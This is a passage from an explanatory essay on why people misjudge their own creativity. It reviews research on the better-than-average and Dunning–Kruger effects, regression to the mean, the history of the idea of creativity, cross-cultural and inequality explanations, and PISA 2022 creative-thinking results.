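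The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings pair by pair. If a student ranked the helmet above the chopstick and did better with the helmet, the prediction for that pair was correct. Ten objects make 45 pairs. Gamma is the share of correct pairs minus the share of incorrect ones, leaving out ties. It averages 0 for random guesses and is 1 when every pair is correct.

| What the prediction was about | Average gamma | Share of pairs predicted correctly |
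|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 0.19 | 59% |
| Variety of ideas | 0.14 | 57% |
| Overall creativity | 0.13 | 56% |
| Originality | −0.12 | 44% |

The students did slightly better than chance at predicting the number and variety of their ideas and their overall creativity. For originality they did slightly worse than chance, though with so few students the difference could be luck. Sun and colleagues suggest that the students favored objects whose uses came to mind easily, and that such uses are the common ones. A simpler explanation is that the originality scores were unreliable, because the researchers judged how rare each answer was using responses from only 32 people.

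Because these students compared objects rather than people, the experiment can't show whether anyone overrates their creativity. It does suggest that originality is especially hard to judge, and other research supports this. Skurnik and Kenett (2026), in *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity*, recruited 236 online participants with an average age of 39, so their results don't depend on students. Participants wrote solutions to everyday dilemmas, such as learning that a close friend at work has behaved unethically while relying on that friend for money. They rated the originality of some of their solutions and the usefulness of others, and a language model trained on experts' ratings scored them all. Participants' ratings correlated with the model's scores at 0.26 for usefulness but only 0.07 for originality, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

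Skurnik and Kenett then had 106 people do both the dilemmas and the AUT. People's ratings of their own originality had a correlation of 0.69 between the two tasks, while the originality of their work had a correlation of only about 0.2. People may have a settled opinion of how original they are and apply it to whatever they have just written, or some people may simply give high marks to everything while others never do.

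Older adults may have a lower opinion of their originality than younger adults. In *Knowing more than we know* (2024), adults in their twenties and sixties did a task that required retrieving words from memory. Both groups underestimated their performance, though by less as they gained practice, and the older group had a lower opinion of its own originality.

### General beliefs and single tasks

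People's opinion of their own creative talent is different from their judgment of how they did on a task. Pretz and McCollum (2014) measured both in *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance*. Ninety fourth-year undergraduates took divergent thinking tests, wrote photo captions and creative essays, and rated their creativity on each task. These ratings correlated with performance. The students' general creative self-confidence did not, although it correlated with the past creative achievements they reported. Similarly, in *Evaluation of Self-Perceptions of Creativity*, scores on four creativity questionnaires correlated with other self-reports but not with objective measures.

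This may be why Lebuda and colleagues' participants put themselves below the middle when just over half of American freshmen call themselves more creative than average. The freshmen rated a general quality, while the participants rated a few ideas for using tires and pens. A man who has written songs for twenty years can reasonably believe that he is creative and also that he came up with poor uses for a tire. His AUT score can show that he overrates his answers, but not whether he is wrong about his songs.

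To check that larger belief, researchers would need to collect people's work over many years, in fields they chose themselves, and have judges compare it with the work of others. Pretz and McCollum's questions about past achievements are a step in that direction, but the students reported those achievements themselves. Someone with a high opinion of their creativity may also remember a school play as more successful than it was.

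## Why people misjudge their rank

Psychologists have several explanations for why people rate their creativity highly in general but sometimes rank themselves too low on a specific task. People may define vague qualities to suit themselves, overlook that a hard task is hard for everyone, or simply want to think well of themselves. Regression to the mean, a statistical effect, may explain why the weakest performers overrate themselves most. These explanations lead to different predictions about creativity, and some of the evidence can distinguish between them.

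### Qualities that people define for themselves

Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989, reprinted 2012) argued in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* that people overrate themselves when a quality is vague enough to cover many kinds of behavior. In a survey of a million SAT takers, every student claimed to be at least average at getting along with others, and a quarter put themselves in the top 1%. For athletic ability, 6% rated themselves below the median. Getting along with others could mean being kind, being funny or keeping the peace, but runners can check their speed against race times.

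Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman explained in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (1995) that people tend to define excellence by the qualities they have themselves. Ambitious people think good leaders are ambitious, and friendly people think good leaders are friendly, so both can call themselves good leaders. People showed no discernible bias on qualities with clear standards, such as punctuality.

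"Creative" is at least as vague as "good leader". If vagueness explains the high ratings, people should rate themselves closer to the middle when a question spells out what counts as creative. But a clearer question should only remove the bias, and Lebuda and colleagues' participants underrated themselves. The question they answered was also still fairly vague, because people could have their own ideas about what makes a use for a tire creative. Vagueness may help to explain the freshmen's ratings, but something else must have lowered the estimates in the tire task.

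### Easy and hard abilities

In 1999 Justin Kruger, one of the two psychologists behind the Dunning–Kruger effect, had 37 Cornell students estimate their percentile among their classmates on eight abilities. They placed themselves above the middle on the easy ones and below it on most of the hard ones. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with 240 American online workers:

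| Ability | Difficulty out of 10 (2022) | Average percentile, 1999 | Average percentile, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 2.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 4.1 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Driving | 5.2 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Telling jokes | 6.1 | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Saving money | 6.6 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Juggling | 7.6 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Playing chess | 7.7 | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Programming | 8.3 | 24.8 | 40.7 |

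Saving money doesn't fit the pattern well, because the online workers thought it was fairly hard but still believed they were good at it. Telling jokes is the closest of the eight tasks to a creative one, and the average self-ranking for it did not differ reliably from the 50th percentile in either study.

Kruger argues that people start from their own skill and don't adjust enough for everyone else's. A man who can't juggle puts himself near the bottom, forgetting that hardly anyone else can juggle either. The 2022 results support this explanation. For telling jokes, people's ratings of their own ability had a weight of 0.75 in predicting their percentile estimates, while their ratings of others' ability had a weight of only 0.04. Across all eight abilities, the online workers rated themselves slightly lower than others on a ten-point scale (6.0 against 6.2), yet put themselves at the 53rd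 percentile.

Korbmacher and colleagues also tested whether difficulty itself changes people's estimates. They asked 225 other workers to rank themselves on easy versions of the eight abilities and 226 workers to do so on hard versions. On average, people put themselves at the 66th percentile for driving an automatic car in their own country, but at the 41st for driving a manual car in a country where people drive on the opposite side of the road. Across all eight abilities, the average percentile estimate was 58.9 for the easy versions and 47.0 for the hard ones.

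This result helps separate difficulty from vagueness. Both sets of versions were more specific than the originals, and both groups rated them as less ambiguous. If vagueness alone caused overplacement, estimates should have moved toward the middle in both groups, but estimates for the easy versions moved further from it. This was a weak test of vagueness, though, because ambiguity ratings fell only from 3.0 out of 10 to 2.7 and 2.8.

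The difficulty effect predicts that people will overrate their creativity when they think of an easy task, such as choosing a birthday present, and underrate it when they think of a hard one, such as writing a novel. It can therefore explain why people rate themselves low on a hard creative task but high on creativity in general, provided that most of them have something easy in mind when they call themselves creative.

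### Sensible guesses from poor information

Kruger's participants seem to err by neglecting how well other people perform. Moore and Healy showed that even someone who reasons sensibly can make the same errors, because people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's. After a surprising result, a sensible person should change their opinion of themselves somewhat and their opinion of others less.

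Suppose Ben is about to do a task scored out of 10, and he expects everyone, including himself, to score 5. The task goes badly and feels like a 2. Ben knows this feeling could be wrong, so he lowers his estimate of his own score only halfway, to 3.5. He is even less sure how others did, since he may just be bad at this kind of task, so he lowers his estimate of their score only a quarter of the way, to 4.25. Ben now believes he did 0.75 points worse than others. If the task was simply hard and everyone scored 2, he has overestimated his own score by 1.5 points and underplaced himself by 0.75.

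The errors reverse when a task is easy, though Ben isn't flattering himself or being modest in either case. If the task feels like an 8, he moves his estimate of his own score to 6.5 and his estimate of others' scores to 5.75. If everyone really scored 8, he has underestimated himself by 1.5 points but overplaced himself by 0.75.

The half and the quarter depend on why a task might feel different from what Ben expected. The task may be harder or easier for everyone, Ben may be better or worse than others, or he may misread how well he did. Moore and Healy's model gives each of these a variance, which measures how much it tends to differ from one occasion to the next. Call the variances D for difficulty, S for skill and M for misreading. Then:

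own estimate = expected score + (D + S) / (D + S + M) × (felt score − expected score)

estimate for others = expected score + D / (D + S + M) × (felt score − expected score)

Skill appears only in the top of the first fraction because Ben's skill affects his own score and nobody else's. In the example, D and S are both 1 and M is 2, which gives 2/4 for Ben and 1/4 for others. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the lead that Ben thinks he has:

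believed lead = S / (D + S + M) × (felt score − expected score)

Learning his own score would make Ben worse at judging his rank. If he learns that it was 2, M falls to zero and the fraction rises from a quarter to a half. He then thinks other people averaged 3.5, so he believes he was 1.5 points behind them instead of 0.75. He would need to see other people's scores to correct the mistake. In the same way, a writer who hears only that her story got a low mark may underplace herself more than before.

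People who can't tell how well they did should make smaller errors of this kind. If M were 6 instead of 2, Ben would think he was less than 0.4 points behind. Someone who drops every ball knows he can't juggle, but someone who lists uses for a tire gets much less feedback. That may be one reason Lebuda and colleagues' participants placed themselves only 4 to 7 points too low, while Kruger's placed themselves more than 20 points too low at juggling.

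Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes mostly fit the model. Before each quiz, participants expected to get 5.36 questions right on average and expected the same of another person. On the easy quizzes they got 8.86 right and thought they had got 8.64, but they overplaced themselves by 0.48 questions. On the medium quizzes, where the average score of 5.92 was close to what they had expected, they made almost no error in estimating their scores or placing themselves. Their mistakes did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds, even though they learned their own score and another participant's after each quiz. This makes sense if the difficulty of each new quiz surprised them. However, under the model, people should switch from overestimating to underestimating their scores at about 5.36, the score they expected beforehand, but the switch came closer to 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people can tell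 more easily how they did on easy questions.

The model explains creativity tasks less well, because in the model people start out expecting to do as well as everyone else. Lebuda and colleagues' participants already placed themselves below the middle before they started listing uses for a brick, and this accounted for about two thirds of the underplacement in the first study and four fifths in the second. Perhaps they remembered earlier occasions when they were asked for ideas and couldn't think of any. The model could treat those occasions as the surprising task, though Lebuda and colleagues' data can't show whether this happened.

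Moore and Healy also argue that people misjudge their rank more on things they can't easily observe in others. That should apply to creativity, because people know all their own ideas but hear only the ones that others mention. Someone who often has amusing thoughts in meetings may not realize that a quiet colleague has them too. If having everyday ideas is easier than people expect, this would lead many to think they are unusually creative.

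### The wish to think well of oneself

The most familiar explanation is that people rate themselves highly because they want to be good. Zell and colleagues describe several results that support it. In one experiment, people who had received negative feedback about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than people who had received none. In another, researchers presented participants' own earlier self-ratings to them as the ratings of the average person, and the participants still rated themselves above average. Misjudging the average person can't explain this result, because the researchers had told participants what the average was.

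This wish may also influence how people define success. In the first of three experiments in the 1995 paper, Dunning and colleagues told 16 Cornell students that they would play a therapist in a role play, and told 16 others that they would watch. All of them then read about Beth, a successful therapist who was tall, had good grades and was the youngest in her family, and rated how much each characteristic had helped her. Students who expected to play the therapist gave more importance to the characteristics they shared with Beth, but those who expected to watch did not. In the second experiment, students who had just failed an intellectual task also favored their own characteristics when explaining what makes a marriage succeed, while those who had done well did not.

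The first experiment was small, and its result was only moderately significant (p < 0.04), so it isn't strong evidence by itself. But it shows why the wish to think well of oneself is hard to separate from the vagueness of the quality being judged. When a quality is vague, people can choose how to define it, and they may choose a flattering definition because they care how they rank.

Some of this evidence has other explanations. Zell and colleagues point out that people may react to criticism by looking for information that confirms what they already believed about themselves. Someone with a high opinion of her intelligence would then defend that opinion because it is familiar, whether or not she finds it pleasant. People also rate their romantic partners, their children and randomly selected strangers as above average. Pride might explain the ratings of partners and children, but not those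 of strangers. Part of the better-than-average effect may come from a tendency to judge any particular person more favorably than an abstract "average" one.

If people overrate themselves partly because they want to think well of themselves, those who value creativity most should overrate their own the most. Culture may matter too. Zell and colleagues report that European Americans show a larger effect for traits such as "independent" and "unique", while East Asians show a larger one for traits such as "cooperative" and "loyal". Creativity seems closer to "unique", so European Americans may be more likely than most to overrate theirs.

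The wish to think well of oneself can't be the main influence on every rating, because Lebuda and colleagues' participants placed themselves below the middle. But few people's self-respect depends on having good ideas about car tires, and the same participants might have rated themselves higher on their poetry.

### How much regression to the mean explains

A weak correlation between people's scores and their estimates is enough to account for the classic Dunning–Kruger pattern, so none of the explanations so far is needed.

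If people in a large group estimate their own percentiles and the estimates average exactly 50, the group has no overall bias. But if the estimates are as widely spread as the true percentiles and the correlation between the two is 0.25, the lowest quarter will still overrate itself and the highest quarter will underrate itself. The lowest quarter's true average is 12.5, which is 37.5 points below the middle. Its average estimate will be only a quarter as far below, or 9.4 points, so it will place itself near the 41st percentile, about 28 points too high. The highest quarter will place itself near the 59th percentile, about 28 points too low. If the correlation were zero, the lowest quarter's average estimate would be 50, which is 37.5 points too high. The gap would disappear only if the correlation were 1.

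Lebuda and colleagues found gaps of 24 to 38 points for the lowest quarter, depending on the study and the question. Regression alone produces a gap of 28 points, which is within that range. The 38-point gap came from the rating that didn't mention other people, which participants made before the 2022 task. These ratings averaged 54 and correlated only 0.15 with people's percentiles. A high average and a low correlation both widen the gap for the lowest quarter.

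The calculation can be made more exact by using the real average and spread of participants' estimates. After the task, a participant who truly ranked ten points higher than another guessed only about two points higher, on average. A straight line with that slope gives nearly the same errors as the ones Lebuda and colleagues found:

| Scored creativity | 2021, straight line | 2021, found | 2022, straight line | 2022, found |
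|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 23 too high | 24 too high | 25 too high | 25 too high |
| Second quarter | 3 too high | 1 too high | 4 too high | 3 too high |
| Third quarter | 16 too low | 15 too low | 16 too low | 15 too low |
| Highest quarter | 38 too low | 38 too low | 36 too low | 37 too low |

The line fits closely while assuming that people's estimates follow their scores equally weakly at every level of creativity, which leaves very little for Kruger and Dunning's theory to explain. But people may still judge themselves poorly. When estimates correlate only weakly with scores, sorting people by score produces regression to the mean, and the correlation may be weak because nobody, creative or not, can tell very well how they did.

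Regression can't explain why a whole group rates itself too high or too low, because errors at the bottom and the top cancel out. The low average estimates in Lebuda and colleagues' studies must therefore have another cause, such as difficulty. By contrast, Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, found that people overestimate their intelligence on average, although their estimates are also only moderately related to their test results.

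The same pattern should appear for most abilities. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses in which people's ratings of their abilities had an average correlation of 0.29 with objective measures, almost the same as in Lebuda and colleagues' studies. Finding the pattern again is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, measured cognitive ability with 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, which should be far more reliable than two or three creativity tasks. They still found the effect, which they attribute to men relatively overestimating their abilities and women relatively underestimating theirs. Better tests reduce regression to the mean, but they can't eliminate it while people judge themselves imperfectly.

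Researchers at Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, also found the effect in their own data, but they have doubts about what it means. They cite a 2024 paper by Gignac suggesting that it may be very small and limited to people with very low IQ scores. These results concern general cognitive ability, and a small effect there may not extend to creativity.

### Where the explanations overlap

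Surveys about a single broad ability usually can't show why people misjudge their rank. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) asked 1,203 Americans to rank themselves among the drivers in their state. With the response scale closest to that of the original 1981 study, 93% said they were safer than the median driver and 91% said they were more skilled. Difficulty, vagueness and the wish to think well of oneself all predict this result, because most adults find ordinary driving fairly easy, "skilled" could mean quick or careful, and few people want to be bad drivers.

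When Koppel and colleagues added an "exactly average" option to the response scale, the share of people claiming more than average skill fell from 91% to 78%. Creativity surveys that force people to choose between above and below average are likely to exaggerate overplacement in the same way.

Researchers could learn more about creativity with Korbmacher and colleagues' method by asking some people to rank themselves on creativity in general, others on an easy creative task such as inventing a nickname for a friend, and others on a hard one such as writing a sonnet. If people misjudge their rank because creativity is vague, they should rank themselves near the middle on both specific tasks. If difficulty is the cause, they should rank themselves above the middle for the nickname and below it for the sonnet. To test whether the wish to think well of oneself also affects estimates, the researchers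 could tell half of each group that the task predicts success in a career they want. This wouldn't make the task easier or more clearly defined, so if people's estimates rose, the most likely reason would be that they cared more about the answer.

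## Where the belief in creative ability comes from

People who rank their own creativity must already think of it as an ability that everyone has to some degree. Few Europeans thought this before the twentieth century. Europeans at first believed that only God could create, and later that a few geniuses could too. The word "creativity" became common only after 1945, when American psychologists and business people began promoting it as something nearly everyone had. People's confidence in their own creativity still varies between countries, and students in the countries that score best on creativity tests are often less confident than students elsewhere.

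### From God to genius

Medieval theologians used the Latin verb *creare*, "to create", for making something out of nothing. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that only God could do this. A painter or a carpenter reshaped materials that already existed. Some Renaissance and seventeenth-century writers compared poets to God because poets invent people and places, but they meant this as praise for great poets and did not extend it to ordinary people.

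According to the eighteenth-century theory of original genius, new ideas come from within a person. In *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), the English poet Edward Young compared an original work to a plant that grows from "the vital root of genius", and imitations to goods manufactured from other people's materials. On this view, too much learning can harm writers by tempting them to copy. Young asked why people born originals die as copies. He also thought genius was more common than his readers supposed, since some geniuses had probably never learned to read or write.

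Immanuel Kant made genius more exclusive in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), defining it as an inborn talent through which nature gives the rule to art. Genius must be original, but nonsense can be original too, so its works must also serve as models for others. This is close to the modern definition of creativity as novelty plus value. Kant believed that geniuses can't explain how their ideas came to them, so nobody can learn to be one. He didn't count even Isaac Newton as a genius, because Newton could show other people every step he had taken. If creative ability is a gift that only a few artists have, ordinary people have no scale on which to rank themselves.

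The noun "creativity" came later still. The earliest example in the Oxford English Dictionary is from 1875 and concerns Shakespeare's "poetic creativity". Few people used the word for several decades after that.

### Creativity for everyone

In 1950 the psychologist J. P. Guilford used his presidential address to the American Psychological Association to complain that his colleagues had neglected creativity. Of about 121,000 titles listed in the field's main index over 23 years, only 186 were on the subject. Guilford thought that creative people have more of certain abilities that nearly everyone has. Researchers could therefore study creativity without finding geniuses, by giving ordinary people short written tests and comparing the scores, as psychologists already did with intelligence. Guilford went on to develop tests of divergent thinking, and the idea that a person's creativity can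 be ranked by percentile comes from this kind of work.

The advertising executive Alex Osborn taught companies to get ideas from their existing employees. He invented brainstorming, in which a group calls out as many ideas as possible and postpones all criticism. He popularized the method in *Applied Imagination* (1953) and later through a foundation for creative education.

Humanistic psychologists such as Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers gave the belief in creative ability a moral side. Maslow thought that people naturally want to fulfill their potential and that creativity is part of it. He wrote in 1954, "What humans can be, they must be." Someone who accepts this has a reason to be disappointed if they don't think they are creative.

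In *The Cult of Creativity*, the historian Samuel Franklin (2023) argues that postwar Americans created the modern concept of creativity to harness the individual for capitalism and the Cold War, and that its main champions were psychologists, engineers and advertisers. The concept suited them partly because it was vague. TU Delft's *New book 'The Cult of Creativity' by Samuel W. Franklin* describes it as more democratic than genius but rarer than intelligence. Cleveland Review of Books' *How Creative was Creativity's Midcentury Moment?* adds that its promoters never settled whether creativity was a trait that some people have more of, as Guilford's tests implied, or something a manager could bring out in anyone.

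The German sociologist Andreas Reckwitz starts his account 150 years earlier. His lecture *Creative Subject and Modernity* (2007), on the subject of his later book *The Invention of Creativity*, begins with a puzzle. Sociologists such as Max Weber described modern society as increasingly rational and disciplined, with little room for self-expression outside the arts. Yet by the 1980s schools, employers and self-help writers all expected people to be creative, and not wanting to be creative seemed almost abnormal.

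To explain this change, Reckwitz looks at three artistic movements that treated the creative self as everyone's true self. The Romantics, around 1800, thought each person had a unique inner world to express, but their admiration for genius and dislike of everyday life limited how far the idea could spread. The avant-garde of the early twentieth century made art out of ordinary objects, so that combining existing things in a surprising way was enough to count as creating. The counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s treated the wish to create as a natural human drive, and looked for it in clothes, music and group life as well as art.

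According to Reckwitz, business and psychology developed their own versions of the idea, which then reinforced the artists' version. Economic writers of the 1910s and 1920s admired entrepreneurs who spotted new opportunities, but saw them as an elite. Management writers extended the ideal to all employees in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s.

Franklin and Reckwitz agree that the 1950s mattered and that business was involved, but they disagree about when the main change happened and who was responsible. Franklin attributes it to American professionals in the postwar decades, while Reckwitz traces it to European artists who rejected middle-class life and whose ideal became dominant only in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Corporatization of Creativity*, a review of Franklin's book, Bunk says that business helped develop the concept of creativity and did not simply borrow the prestige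 of the arts. That makes it harder to argue that companies adopted the ideal late from artists.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Franklin traces a word and the research and training that grew up around it, while Reckwitz traces an ideal of what a person should be. Franklin's history better explains how people came to think of creativity as a measurable ability, since Romantic poets did not think of it that way. Reckwitz's better explains why people want to have that ability.

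Neither history can explain why a particular person today thinks she is creative. Historians rely heavily on the writings of artists, psychologists and managers, who were promoting the idea, and ordinary people may have ignored much of it. After decades of such promotion, American freshmen are still less likely to call themselves above average in creativity than in academic ability, so the promotion can't have made creativity especially easy to claim.

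### Children, schools and popular myths

Edward Young asked why originals die as copies, and a modern answer is that all children are creative until school trains it out of them. The British educator Ken Robinson made the best-known case for this in his 2006 talk "Do Schools Kill Creativity?" Reckwitz points out that people often think of creativity as a natural inner quality that society represses. This belief protects people's high opinion of themselves, because someone who does badly on a creative task can conclude that school suppressed their talent rather than that they have little.

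Benedek and colleagues measured how common such beliefs are in a 2021 survey of 1,261 people in the United States, Germany, Austria, Poland, Georgia and China. Participants marked 15 myths about creativity and 15 research-based facts as true, false or unknown. Three Korean psychologists, 장, 김 and 서 (2023), in *한국 성인들의 창의성 신화에 대한 믿음 및 관련 변인 탐색*, repeated the survey with 668 Korean adults and compared the results. The table shows approval of seven of the myths:

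| Myth | Korea | China | Other five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group brainstorming produces more ideas than thinking alone | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Children are more creative than adults | 77% | 71% | 68% |
| Creative work often comes from sudden inspiration | 62% | 65% | 56% |
| Creativity is essentially the same as art | 66% | 58% | 36% |
| Long schooling harms children's creativity | 35% | 48% | 50% |
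| Creativity is a rare, inborn gift | 45% | 36% | 27% |
| Each person has a fixed amount of creativity | 34% | 12% | 21% |

Both the older idea of genius and the newer idea that everyone is creative are still popular. Most people think children are more creative than adults, but a quarter to nearly half also agree that creativity is a rare gift.

Each "don't know" counts as half an approval in these percentages, so someone who always answered "don't know" would score 50%, and someone who guessed at random would average the same. Approval of the myths averaged 50% in the original survey and 53% in Korea, so these averages alone don't show that people hold many false beliefs. Approval of the facts was higher, averaging 68% in the original survey and 69% in Korea. However, among 337 of the Koreans, those who accepted more myths also accepted more facts (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests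 that some people tend to mark everything as true.

Some of the myths may also be partly true. One is that people have more ideas when they brainstorm in a group. Experiments since the 1950s have generally found that a group has fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. But a reader could take the statement to mean that a group has more ideas than one person, which is usually true. Whether children are more creative than adults depends on the definition of creativity, because a young child's ideas may be stranger than an adult's but are less likely to work.

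Testing whether school harms creativity is hard because nearly all children go to school, and they get older while they are there. Researchers could compare children of almost the same age who were born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school, since one group will have had an extra year of it. If school harms creativity, that group should be less creative.

Benedek and colleagues counted it as a fact that outstanding creative work, such as a successful novel, usually takes at least ten years of deliberate practice. In China 62% of respondents agreed, and in Korea 52% did, but only 33% agreed in the other five countries. People who don't believe this have less reason to take their own lack of practice as a sign that they lack creative ability.

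These beliefs may come partly from popular media. Benedek and colleagues found that people who got their knowledge from television, social media and friends believed more of the myths. 장 and colleagues found the same in Korea, though the correlation was only 0.19. Benedek and colleagues also found that people who considered themselves creative believed fewer myths. Both results are correlations, so television may teach people myths, or people with little interest in research may watch more television.

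### Do people everywhere flatter themselves?

The histories by Franklin and Reckwitz are about the United States and Europe. If the habit of rating oneself highly also comes from Western culture, people elsewhere should do it less. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do. They use the term "self-enhancement" for the tendency to exaggerate one's good qualities relative to other people's.

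Steven Heine and colleagues hold that the wish to self-enhance is cultural and is stronger among Westerners, especially North Americans. In 2007 they reported that Westerners self-enhanced significantly more than East Asians in 79 of 81 studies. The usual explanation is that Western cultures encourage people to seek personal success and stand out, while East Asian cultures emphasize harmony and belonging more. Constantine Sedikides and colleagues hold instead that everyone wants to think well of themselves, and does so on the qualities their culture values. On this view, an American will overrate her independence and a Japanese person his loyalty.

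Results on qualities such as "loyal" and "cooperative" can settle the argument, because Heine would expect East Asians to self-enhance less than Americans on these too, while Sedikides would expect them to self-enhance at least as much. Both sides expect Americans to rate themselves more highly on qualities such as "independent", so results on those don't help decide between them.

Zell and colleagues, one of whom is Sedikides, looked at this in their meta-analysis of the better-than-average effect. Across all the studies, the effect did not differ significantly between European-American samples (a group that included Australians and Britons) and East Asian ones. But the studies asked about different qualities in different ways, which could hide a real difference. The fairer comparison uses studies that tested both groups with the same questions:

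| Qualities rated | Samples | European Americans | East Asians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Individualistic, such as "unique" | 3 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Collectivistic, such as "loyal" | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The last row supports Sedikides, since East Asians rated themselves above average on collectivistic qualities about as strongly as European Americans did. But it includes only three samples, and Zell and colleagues call for more research before drawing strong conclusions. They also left out articles in other languages, and think studies finding no cultural difference may be harder to publish.

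Some of the 1.03 may also come from people's habit of rating any individual, even a stranger, above the average person. Researchers could check this by asking the same people to rate a stranger on loyalty and comparing the two ratings.

Creativity now seems to be an individualistic quality, but if East Asian schools and employers come to prize it, Sedikides's theory predicts that people there will start to overrate their own creativity.

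### Income inequality

A third explanation is economic inequality. Loughnan, Kuppens and colleagues (2011), in *Economic inequality is linked to biased self-perception*, point out that Japan and the United States differ in income inequality as well as in culture. Japan is one of the most equal developed countries and the United States is one of the least, so comparing only these two can't show which difference matters. Being better than other people brings larger rewards in an unequal society, so people there may have more reason to see themselves that way.

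Loughnan and colleagues surveyed 1,625 people in 15 countries on five continents, nearly all of them university students. Participants rated how much of each of 20 traits or values they had compared with the average student, and how desirable each one was. On average, each extra point of desirability on a seven-point scale went with a self-rating 0.24 points higher. The increase was 0.40 in Venezuela and 0.07 in Japan, and it was statistically significant in every country.

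The researchers compared these figures with each country's Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has it all. Across the 15 countries, the correlation between inequality and self-enhancement was 0.79. Once the analysis included inequality, a country's individualism score did not help predict self-enhancement. For example, Venezuela and Japan are both collectivist, but Venezuela is far more unequal.

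The correlation is strong but rests on 15 data points. Even if Loughnan and colleagues had chosen the countries at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.93. Unequal countries also differ from equal ones in many other ways. University students in a very unequal country may really be more privileged than most people, which could affect their ratings even though the question asked them to compare themselves with other students. The American participants were the exception. Loughnan and colleagues recruited them online and asked them to compare themselves with the average person.

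An earlier experiment suggests that inequality might have this effect by increasing competition, which may make people rate themselves more highly. When Japanese participants competed for a prize that only the winner would get, they self-enhanced about as much as Americans usually do. However, Loughnan and colleagues did not measure how competitive their own participants felt.

The survey covered 80 traits and values at once, so it says little about creativity in particular.

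### What fifteen-year-olds believe and how they score

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which is best known for testing 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. In 2022 PISA also tested creative thinking in 64 countries and other school systems. According to *Exploring creative thinking skills in PISA*, the test had 32 tasks in writing, visual design, and social and scientific problem-solving. Students had to produce varied ideas, produce original ones, and improve on ideas they were given. Scores ran from 0 to 60, and the OECD average was 33.

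Students also answered questions about themselves. OECD's *Student beliefs and attitudes towards creative thinking* reports that 72% of students in OECD countries were confident that they could be creative, and that confidence fell when the questions became more specific:

| Students were confident that they could... | OECD average |
|---|---|
| Think of good ideas for helping people in need | 71% |
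| Come up with creative ideas for school projects | 62% |
| Tell creative stories | 61% |
| Invent new things | 58% |
| Make creative drawings | 55% |
| Think of good ideas for science experiments | 50% |

This fits the research on vague and difficult abilities, because most people can remember helping someone, but fewer have designed an experiment. The questions measured students' confidence, not their rank, so the answers can't show how many students overrated themselves.

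Within countries, students who were more confident in their creativity did slightly better on the creativity test. A student who was one standard deviation more confident than another scored 0.8 points higher on average, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation in test scores, after the OECD adjusted for student and school characteristics such as family background. Mathematics scores were a much better guide to how students did on the test. They accounted for 28.4% of the differences in creativity scores, while confidence and the three other attitudes that the OECD measured, such as imagination, each accounted for between 1% and 4.4%.

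Between countries, more favorable attitudes toward creative thinking tend to go with lower scores. Students in Latin America had some of the most favorable attitudes but average or low scores, while students in many high-scoring European countries had less favorable ones. Singapore is the clearest case of high scores and low confidence. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2024) reported in *Singapore Students Show High Levels of Creative Thinking Skills* that the country's students came first with an average of 41 points, and that about 60% of them reached the top two of the six levels, compared with 27% across the OECD. Yet only 47% believed they could tell good stories, 42% that they could make good drawings and 43% that they could invent new things, each 13 or 14 percentage points below the OECD average.

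Students may be comparing themselves with the people around them. A student who scores 37 would be below average in Singapore and above average in a typical OECD country, so she might doubt her creativity in Singapore but be sure of it in the other country. This would explain why confidence rises with scores within each country, but not why it is lower in high-scoring countries, because the average student would be equally confident everywhere. Something else must also differ between countries, such as norms of modesty, how hard schoolwork is, or how readily students tick "agree". Researchers could separate some of these explanations by having students everywhere rate the same short descriptions of imaginary students. If Singaporeans gave those students low ratings too, they would be using a stricter standard for everyone.

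The Singapore results don't quite fit either Sedikides or Loughnan. Singapore's schools appear to value creativity, since 80% of its students said their teachers did, compared with 70% across the OECD. The country is also more unequal than most rich countries. By their accounts, both facts should raise students' opinion of their own creativity. But classmates may not admire what teachers praise, and asking students about telling stories differs from asking them to compare themselves with the average person.

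Girls scored higher than boys throughout, and in most countries with a gender gap in creative confidence, they were also more confident. But in Korea, Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan, Indonesia and Brazil, boys were more confident despite scoring lower. Local ideas about boys and girls are a likelier cause than national differences in schools or general standards of modesty, which boys and girls in the same country share.

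The self-reports also have weaknesses. For example, 23% of students said they expected to complete a doctorate, and the OECD suspects that some of them ticked every box. *From Research to Practice* notes concerns about whether the creativity questionnaire covers the qualities it is meant to measure. In *Revisiting educational assumptions*, Kagan, Dumas and Kim (2026) analyzed data from 372,193 students and found that those who reported more creative activities, such as art classes, scored lower. The correlations were −0.25 for activities in school and −0.32 for those outside it, and the pattern held in 47 of 49 countries. The activities themselves may not be harmful, because weaker students could be more likely to exaggerate how much they do. If so, the same exaggeration would make the link between confidence and scores look weaker than it is.

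### What parents tell children

In the 18 countries and economies where the OECD could compare parents' and children's answers, parents were more likely than their children to call the child very creative. Across the OECD members in this group, an average of 76% of parents did so, 12 percentage points more than the share of children. The parents' judgments had some basis, since the children they called very creative scored about 2 points higher than others, but three quarters of children can't be unusually creative.

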